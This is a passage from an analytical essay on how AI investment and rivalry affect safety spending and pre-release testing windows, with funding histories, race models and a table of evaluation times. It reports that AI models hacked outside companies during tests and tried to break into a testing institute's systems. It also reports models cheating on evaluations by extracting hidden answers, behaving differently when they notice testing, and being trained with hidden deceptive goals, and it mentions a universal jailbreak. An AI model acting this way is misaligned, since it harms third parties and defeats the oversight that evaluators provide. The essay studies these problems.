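The study supports one step of the argument that booms pay for safety, namely that booms fund ventures investors would consider too strange when funding is scarce. But it measured patents and share values, which don't distinguish a company developing ways to find faults in AI models from one developing ways to make them more powerful. The risk in the study also fell on investors who had agreed to take it, whereas an AI accident could harm people who had not.

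The higher failure rate also matters because safety work depends on people who have learned how models go wrong. *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup* (2026) found that jobs created in hot venture markets are significantly shorter-lived. A safety start-up may fail just as its team becomes useful, although the members can take what they know to another lab.

### Anthropic's early investors

Anthropic is the most successful safety-minded venture to have raised money before it had anything to sell. According to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026), it raised $124 million in May 2021, in a round led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and $580 million in April 2022, when it had about 40 staff. It didn't release Claude until March 2023, and its revenue that year was $41 million, a small fraction of what investors had already put in.

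Some of the early money was plainly speculative. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, held roughly 8% of Anthropic. That stake was sold in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. FTX's collapse did not force Anthropic to return any money, because a company keeps what it receives for its shares even if the shareholder goes bankrupt. A lab that pays for safety work by selling shares is safer in this respect than one that borrows.

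Anthropic's founders argued that safety research needed this much money. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Vox in 2023 that the work was "very, very bottlenecked by being able to do experiments on frontier models". In one project, the researcher Evan Hubinger was building a version of Claude with a public goal of being helpful and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to learn which training methods would remove the deception.

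Kaplan's point was strong in 2023, when few outsiders could retrain a model of that quality. It is weaker now that models anyone can download for free are only a few months behind the paid ones. Researchers can run many such experiments on these models without owning a frontier lab, though they still need computing power and can't study the newest systems this way.

The investors also accepted unusual terms. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in 2023 that anyone interested only in returns might be better off investing elsewhere. Public shareholders still have limited say. The founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake chooses most of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. But once a company has signed computing contracts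 worth hundreds of billions of dollars, it faces commercial pressure even if its shareholders are patient. Anthropic was free of that pressure for about two years, and by the end of November 2026 it was a listed company worth about $1.4 trillion.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The company promised to build a safe superintelligence, an AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field, without releasing other products first and without short-term commercial pressure. In 2025, with about 20 employees, it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, six times its valuation the previous September.

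In July 2026 Nvidia made what it called a "substantial" investment in Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which still had no product or revenue (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). Neither company disclosed the amount. 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, put it at $5 billion. SSI had previously raised more than $3 billion (The Insider, *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*, 2026), and a month after the deal Globes reported its total funding as $7 billion (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026), which would make Nvidia's share somewhat less than $4 billion.

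These sums show that investors in a boom will pay for years of research without sales. It is much harder to judge whether the research has made AI safer, because the company has disclosed little about its work beyond Sutskever's remark that it concerns overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. A lab with no product also has no users to discover its mistakes and no release for third-party evaluators to test.

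Having no customers also does not free a company from everyone with a commercial interest. Safe Superintelligence had relied mainly on Google's chips, and the Nvidia deal moved it to a rival supplier that gained rare access to its research, 余 reported. The company expects the money to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. By late August it appeared close to showing a first product, according to Globes. Selling a product before reaching superintelligence would break its founding promise, and with billions in hand, the company could not plausibly cite a shortage of cash as the reason.

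### Companies that sell safety tools

Investors have also backed companies that sell safety tools to the labs. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behavior. In February 2026 it announced it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Later that year OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had spoken to Goodfire several times during the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand why the company's models had broken into other systems.

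A fourfold rise in price within a year would be a good return for Goodfire's investors, who include Anthropic. But OpenAI's interest followed an accident, so the boom explains only part of that interest. A sale could also leave other labs without an independent supplier. Goodfire raised money to design models as well as to examine them, so its methods may make models more capable.

Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities, announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million. Anthropic and Meta both used the firm, a sign of real demand for outside testing. But badly configured tests let Anthropic's agents attack outside companies, and a Meta model similarly reached the internet during one of Irregular's tests and hacked another company, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. When several labs depend on the same young firm,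 its mistakes can affect all of them.

### Whether the market rewards safe AI

If safety sold well, none of these ventures would still depend on investors' patience. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that building reliable and secure AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it".

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers, including more than half of the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue), each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 customers a year earlier. The Indian Express reported that existing customers spent roughly nine times as much as they had the year before.

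But customers may simply like how well Claude writes code. Anthropic's third-quarter slowdown came when users were happier with OpenAI's models, even though OpenAI had a worse summer. Buyers seem to have cared more about model quality than about developers' safety records.

Two decisions by Anthropic to hold back are better tests. In April 2026 it gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model because of its hacking abilities. A month later investors valued the company at $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February. The restriction did not put them off, though it also showed them how powerful the model was.

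Investors responded similarly to the November delay in pretraining. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45. But *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) pointed out that the rise also coincided with reports of a coming announcement on encryption, rumours of strong November sales and the addition of the shares to widely followed stock indices. The episode suggests only that investors will tolerate a six-week delay by a company whose sales are growing quickly.

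Some customers have punished Anthropic for limiting how its AI can be used. The US administration moved to restrict the company's government business after Anthropic opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Financial Express.

Customers will probably pay for safety they notice, such as an agent that doesn't delete their files. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people. Insurers often price such risks, but Anthropic warned that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported that the company also warned that a serious accident at any frontier lab could damage the whole industry's reputation. A careful lab therefore pays the full cost of precautions that also benefit its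 rivals.

### How a safety lab can speed up the race

Critics have long objected that a boom turns safety-minded labs into additional competitors in the AI race. In 2023 Anthropic told investors that its models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy". In thezvi's reading of its prospectus, the company's core business plan by 2026 was to have AI improve AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not succeed. Only about 6% of its research computing went to safety in a sample week in July. When Anthropic listed its shares, some safety advocates signed an open letter condemning its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

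Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model gives the objection some support. If all teams are fully hostile to one another and know each other's capabilities, adding a third team to a two-team race raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 75%.

That calculation assumes the newcomer is as hostile as the others. If it is less hostile, its place in the race matters. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e). The relevant enmity is the runner-up's, because the runner-up is the one tempted to cut corners and overtake. If the runner-up is a safety-minded lab with no enmity (e = 0), it has no reason to cut corners, so the leader can take full precautions unless a hostile third lab is close behind. If the safety-minded lab is instead ahead by 0.2 and the runner-up is fully hostile (e = 1), the leader can manage a safety level of only 0.2, however good its intentions.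 Anthropic has chosen to compete for the lead, the position in which a lab's goodwill helps safety least in this model.

A real lab can do things that the model leaves out, such as publishing safety research that rivals use, hiring people who would otherwise work for less careful companies, and supporting laws that bind everyone. Anthropic has called for such laws, and its six-week delay shows that it will sometimes slow down alone, though not by much. Safe Superintelligence contributes less in these ways, because rivals can't learn from research it keeps secret. The objection is weakest against companies such as Goodfire and Irregular, which do not train frontier models, although their income depends on labs that do.

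The harm from an extra lab in the race also depends on how fast the others would have gone without it. If OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs would have released the same models on the same dates anyway, Anthropic's safety research is nearly all gain. If Anthropic's success pushed them to spend more and release sooner, the investment that funded its safety research also added some danger.

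## The case that rivalry, and not investment, sets the pace

People who hold the third view think that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese labs would have hurried with or without an investment boom. Labs compete with one another for users and researchers, American labs compete with Chinese ones, and few laws make any of them wait. Many of the people in charge also believe that whoever first builds very capable AI will gain power that latecomers can never take away. If this view is right, a stock-market crash would leave the labs with less money but the same reasons to rush.

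### Fear of coming second

According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race leaves less time and fewer resources for alignment research and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. Fear that a rival will turn a technical lead into lasting dominance can push even responsible developers to cut corners. The paper cites Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare this thinking to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think that way might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

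Anthropic uses a milder version of this reasoning to justify its part in the race. In an essay on how the race might stand in 2028, it argued that democracies must lead because the leaders can shape the rules. Amodei (2026) rejected a halt to AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A fall in share prices would not weaken either argument.

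Pulling far ahead in AI may not bring a country lasting power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers the possibility that AI improves itself so quickly that one country gains a large lead. That country would gain lasting power only if it stayed in control of its systems, and rapid self-improvement makes losing control more likely. This is a good reason not to race, but leaders can keep racing if they mistakenly believe the power would last.

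An experiment suggests that rivalry can produce risky choices even without investors. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people recruited online played a two-player race and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. They could see both players' progress, earnings and previous moves. Unsafe development carried a risk of a setback for that player alone, of up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. Falling behind led players to choose unsafe development. But strangers in an online game have no regulators, engineers or reputation to consider, so the result is only weak evidence of how a lab's managers behave.

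The law does little to slow competing labs. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the published policies of twelve companies. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and several measured risk relative to their competitors, so one lab's lapse could lower the standard for the rest. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the maximum of $1 million per violation is what Anthropic took in every six or seven minutes at October's pace.

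### A race between two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Their model has no investors, and the outcome depends on the gap in capability between the states, the winner's advantage (W), the cost of losing control (C), and uncertainty about whether anyone can build such a system. W runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. In the model, racing carries a 15% chance of disaster.

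A simplified version shows how the choice works. A state scores 1 for winning safely, 1 − W if the other state wins safely, and −C in a disaster. Suppose the two are evenly matched, and a state that races against a paused rival always wins. If both pause, each can expect 1 − W/2. A state that breaks the pause can expect 0.85 − 0.15C. Neither gains by breaking it as long as:

C ≥ W/0.3 − 1

When the winner takes everything (W = 1), a disaster must be at least 2.3 times as bad as winning is good for a pause to hold. When W = 0.7, it must be at least 1.3 times as bad. But if one state races anyway, then however bad the disaster would be, the other does better to race as well, because pausing alone would not prevent it. So even two states that both prefer a pause have to trust each other. In the full model, however, a paused state sometimes still wins, so it may do better to pause alone if the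 disaster would be bad enough.

Roussel and colleagues found that the temptation to race is strongest when the states are nearly level. American leaders' public statements also point towards racing. President Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* pointed out that both remarks put W at its maximum, which leaves the least room for an agreement.

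### What leaders said about slowing down

The argument became public in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing the growth of AI's abilities in three steps. Companies would give third-party evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own. It wanted other companies to join it before it slowed down, which is how a lab in a race would behave. Two months later, it postponed a training run by six weeks on its own, so rivalry does not rule out every delay.

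The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within two days. The investor Michael Burry called their united front "self-serving" and said warnings of danger work as hype before share sales, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). That motive may explain some of the enthusiasm at companies preparing to list, but it explains less at Google DeepMind, whose parent company has been public since 2004.

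President Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought it would help China. In a phone call to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, he dismissed the dangers of AI as a "hoax" and said the campaign for a slowdown helped political opponents and perhaps China. He also had economic reasons. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO takes call from Trump on stage* reported that he called data centres "the oil of the next 20, 25 years" and said they make people and states wealthy. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that he described calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy". His administration has since backed outside evaluators in a voluntary accord.

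Huang agreed with Trump during the call but also called Jacob Coxon courageous for voicing his concerns. He thought the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. The next day he advised companies to "run as fast as you can" and said they needed no new regulations, because they could simply hold products back until they knew them to be safe. A company that held a product back would lose income while its rivals kept selling, and the people who blame rivalry doubt that companies will do so. Huang also has an obvious interest, since Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% on the day of the call as investors worried that spending on AI might slow.

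Chinese officials objected mainly to the idea of containing China. Amodei had called for continued limits on sales of advanced chips to the country. When asked about the appeals for a slowdown, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that threat narratives, confrontation and "malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. He did not say whether China would slow down, so a Financial Express (2026) editorial went too far in concluding that China had already rejected a slowdown.

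Other Chinese officials were wary of American motives. The Commerce Ministry accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly on AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security wanted faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI's security risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the newspaper that Beijing would wonder what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington restricted China's access to chips.

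NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* observed that Amodei and Trump disagreed about the speed of AI development but agreed that China must not catch up. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), Amodei also accepted that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down.

### How much time the American lead allows

The American lead over Chinese labs may allow more delay than either side of that argument assumes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lead at about seven months, measured by release date. The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese labs recover half of that lead through distillation, or training their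 models on the answers of American ones.

Sixteen times is four doublings, so on these figures each halving of American computing power would shorten the lead by a little over three months. American labs could give up half their computing power and still be ahead. Holding finished models back for longer might shorten the lead even less, because Chinese labs would also have to wait for new models to learn from. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%.

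These are rough estimates, and the one for distillation rests on little evidence, but they still weaken the claim that competition with China leaves no time for testing. They do not show that a lab has time to test when it is a month ahead of another American lab and its customers can switch to that rival's models at once.

### Why a lab might underinvest even without rivals

A lab may also spend too little on safety because other companies receive much of the benefit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single provider that sells access to a language model to m competing firms. The firms bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice. Both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training. The provider's training helps every firm but suits each one less well than the firm's own, so n of the provider's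 training examples are worth only n^ρ of a firm's, where ρ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the firms do some training of their own, at a cost of λ per example, and the provider's examples cost λₚ each. By supplying n examples, the provider saves the firms mλn^ρ in total and spends λₚn. The industry as a whole does best when the provider continues until one more example saves only what it costs:

n = (mρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1 − ρ))

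But the provider has to negotiate its fees, and it receives only a share φ of the saving. If it charges a flat subscription, it stops at:

n = (φmρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1 − ρ))

With ten firms, equal costs, and both ρ and φ at one half, the best level for the industry is 25, but the provider chooses 6.25, a quarter as much. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each bargains separately.

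The size of the market appears in neither formula. This suggests that the gap would exist in both good and bad markets, although Tsoy's model has no booms or busts and so is not a direct test of this. Total spending on safety does grow with the market, because accidents cost more when firms sell more. A slump in sales could therefore make products less safe even if the provider's share of the ideal effort stayed the same.

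While the firms still do their own training, they also make up for whatever the provider leaves out, so the gap wastes money but does not make the final product more dangerous. Tsoy does not cover catastrophic risks, and customers could hardly make up for missing work there. A travel agency, for example, can teach a chatbot its cancellation policy but can't find out whether the underlying model would attack other companies' computers.

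Rivalry also encourages safety spending in the model. The firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with lower accident costs can take sales from its competitors. Amodei described a similar effect in hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and wrote that those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

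Tsoy's result supports only part of the third view. It gives a reason for weak safety spending that doesn't depend on an investment boom. But with a single provider, that reason doesn't depend on competition between labs either.

### Developers with different sources of money

Google and Meta earn large profits from advertising, so they depend less on outside investors than OpenAI and Anthropic do. If investors set the pace, Google and Meta should be in less of a hurry. Google was slow at first. It unveiled a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from general release. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and less than four months later Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public. Google's need for investors' money had not grown in that time, which suggests that it sped up because of competition from OpenAI.

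Shareholders can still put pressure on a company that does not need their cash. Google's parent, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day in February 2023, when an advertisement for Bard contained a factual error. The big technology firms have also begun to borrow much more. According to Financial Express, the five largest data-centre operators, a group that normally includes Google and Meta, issued about $35 billion a year in bonds and other debt from 2020 to 2024, $93 billion in 2025 and $170 billion in 2026 by mid-September. It is therefore harder now than in 2023 to compare self-funded labs with investor-funded ones.

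The winter of 2022–23 came closest to being a period when money tightened and releases did not slow. The Nasdaq fell by a third in 2022, and Anthropic's backer FTX collapsed that November. ChatGPT came out the same month, followed in March by OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. But Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, so the shortage hardly affected OpenAI, the lab setting the pace. The fall in AI shares since October 2026 has not yet provided a better test, because OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to raise money.

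The strength of a company's published safety policy is not closely related to its source of funding. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere the lowest, 8%, though both grew on investors' money. Microsoft, which has ample profits of its own, scored 25% on having a senior executive responsible for risk, the same as Cohere. The median for the whole group was 18%, so weak commitments were common regardless of funding source. The scores measure what companies promise, and companies may do more or less than they promise.

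Chinese labs have far less computing power and tend to rush their models out, according to ChinaTalk, while OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models in-house for months. This counts against the view that heavy investment is the main cause of haste, and it fits the idea that labs hurry when they are behind. But the Chinese labs are poorer as well as behind, so it fits equally well with the view that rich labs have the money to wait. Release speed also doesn't show how much testing a lab does, since a company may keep a model in-house to use it for its own research.

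### Where money and rivalry work together

Rivalry gives a lab a reason to hurry, and investment can add rivals and increase what each stands to gain or lose. In the two-firm example, the bigger prize speeds the firms up only because each has a competitor.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) treated rivalry and investment as a single pressure, describing a few lightly regulated companies in a race "to win market share and attract investor cash". Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and Mills argued that frontier labs will have to outpace their competitors to profit from that investment.

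Commercial interests have also encouraged the rivalry between countries. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* described it as part of a long campaign by technology leaders who benefited from the idea of a race. Wang later co-wrote the warning that fear of losing could make officials accept a high risk of disaster. Chinese competition is real, but companies can still profit from the fear of it and have paid to spread that fear, so the fear is not wholly independent of money.

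In early 2025, Anthropic was hurrying to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet because competitors were rushing out their own models. In the same days, according to a magazine feature reposted on Readwise, Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. Both were reasons to avoid a delay, and Amodei himself might not have known which mattered more.

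## Whether testing time has shrunk as investment has grown

Anthropic let METR, an American nonprofit that measures how well AI systems can work on their own, test Claude 3.7 Sonnet before the model's hurried release in February 2025. METR did most of its testing in a single week. If investors' money or rivalry puts pressure on safety practice, testing periods like this should have become shorter as the boom grew.

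*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* is the fullest public record, a list that its author compiled with Claude and then spot-checked. It draws on METR's reports and on system cards, in which labs describe a new model and the tests they ran on it. The list includes only outside testing for which somebody disclosed a duration, so it may not be typical of the industry. Testers who receive a model seven days before launch may also spend fewer than seven days testing it.

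### OpenAI's testing from GPT-4 to 2025

OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before it released the model. Outsiders had about two and a half months with early versions of GPT-4o, which came out on 13 May 2024. But The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's own safety team had to fit its tests for catastrophic dangers into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. The time outside testers get can therefore be a poor guide to how long internal teams have.

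In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, and the tests had also become less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compared the new testing periods, sometimes under a week, with the six months that testers had for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that its evaluations took less time because automated tests had made them more efficient.

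Eight sources are good evidence that OpenAI's testers had less time than before. But using GPT-4 as the baseline can exaggerate the drop, because OpenAI began testing it before ChatGPT came out, when hardly anyone was waiting for the company's next model.

### Published evaluation windows

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that outside testers had one week with Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, puts AISI's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at ten hours of manual testing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before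 its release.

The other entries in the table come from the documents that the list of testing timelines quotes.

| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Recruited experts | About six months | City AM |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" | Google technical report |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Recruited experts | About two and a half months | System card |
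| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR report |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About one week | METR report |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | System card |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | System card and METR report |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Outside testers | One week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | METR report |
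| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR report |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | System card |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | AISI | About ten hours of manual testing | *Claude Opus 4.6* |
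| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | System card |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | AISI | None before release | Ticong |

Testing time fell most between GPT-4 and late 2024, and has since both risen and fallen. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then dropped to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI's valuation was climbing throughout, so more investment did not mean less time for METR. The criticism of April 2025 may have helped lengthen METR's testing time.

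AISI's time with Anthropic's models looks more like a decline, from about a week in late 2025 to three working days in February 2026 and none in September. But the September case is unusual, because Anthropic let only selected American organisations use Mythos 5.1 and had given AISI earlier Mythos models. AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra days before, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, so British testers had not lost access to frontier models in general. METR did test Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic reported that METR's findings agreed with its own view of how far the model could speed up AI research.

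Releases have also come closer together. Fourteen months passed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 Sol about two months later, and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came twelve days later. An outside group that wanted four weeks with each release would have had to test both at once.

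### The European benchmark

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most methods and serious risks. Stelling and colleagues explained that developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems.

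Since then, only one testing window has come close to the benchmark of 20 business days. METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released it 20 business days later, on 7 August. But METR's active work took three weeks, and it is unclear whether its access lasted until release. AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the benchmark.

A shorter testing window can be reasonable when a new model differs little from the last. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond its most capable existing model, and Charnock and colleagues think lighter access might be enough for minor updates. This reasoning does not apply to Opus 4.6, because Anthropic wrote that the margin for ruling out the next level of danger was narrowing.

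### What testers cannot do in a week

Charnock and colleagues say that outsiders who have one to three weeks to test a model can usually find only obvious weaknesses. The outsiders can run existing tests and try known tricks, but they rarely have time to design new tests or adapt old ones to the model.

Apollo Research received a first version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for testing on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. References to possible testing appeared so often in the model's outputs that its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would behave in real use. Apollo would have needed new experiments to get round this, and expected them to take significant time. It gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

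Elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do, also suffers. A model may fail a test because the tester gave it poor instructions or tools. In one of Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.6 had to speed up a small program that runs on AI chips. Anthropic considered a 300-fold speed-up equal to 40 hours of an expert's work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with a new scaffold, the software that organises a model's work and gives it tools. That was more than double its result with the standard setup, which must therefore have been below 214-fold. A tester who had time only for the standard setup would have placed the model below the 300-fold threshold.

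Testers also need to repeat runs, because a model can behave well nine times and badly the tenth. Over four days in July 2026, AISI made 122 attempts at hacking tests with seven models, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. That is an average of about 17 attempts per model. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, the chance that 17 independent runs all miss it is:

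0.95^17 ≈ 42%

With 60 runs, the chance of missing it falls to about 5%. More computers can replace some of the extra days if the lab lets testers use them.

Odd results are harder to hurry. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (judged by how long it takes a skilled person) that a model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates, which depend on how it treated the cheating:

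| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR considered none of these reliable. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, but it based this partly on other scores that OpenAI supplied, which made the outside test a weaker check than it appeared.

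Catching the cheating also takes work. AISI built an automated monitor, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and compared its results with examples people had identified by hand. It still treats the monitor's counts as minimums. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems.

Testing time may also run out before testers can check a fix. In six hours of expert work, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a trick that defeats the model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI could not properly test the final version. Although AISI had done the most useful part of its job by finding the jailbreak,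 the public still had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

Better safeguards also take longer to test. In December 2025, AISI reported that breaking into models took its testers 40 times as long as two years earlier, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Testing in a fixed window is therefore less thorough than it was.

### Testers' working conditions

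In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks to test a model (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often had to share a single connection to the model, with capped usage. If four groups share such a connection equally, each can ask only as many questions in four weeks as it could have asked alone in one.

Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a client wanted a hacking test based on serious, unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about those flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

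Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the short windows and limited access to the fact that labs let testers in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR said it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on confidential information. It asked readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

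Some testing conditions have improved. For that evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual safeguards and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR also learned about misbehaviour inside OpenAI that it could not have found by questioning the model. A few days with this kind of access may be more useful than several weeks with an ordinary account. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that groups testing Claude Fable 5 through the public version had more difficulty. Anthropic's filters blocked some of their questions or sent them to a weaker model, and some groups held back their private tests because Anthropic would keep the data for 30 days.

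### More testing per day

OpenAI's defence that automation saves time is partly convincing. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of the model's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's own staff. A person spending ten minutes on each task would need 9,000 hours to review them all, or more than four years of full-time work. The company found roughly half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

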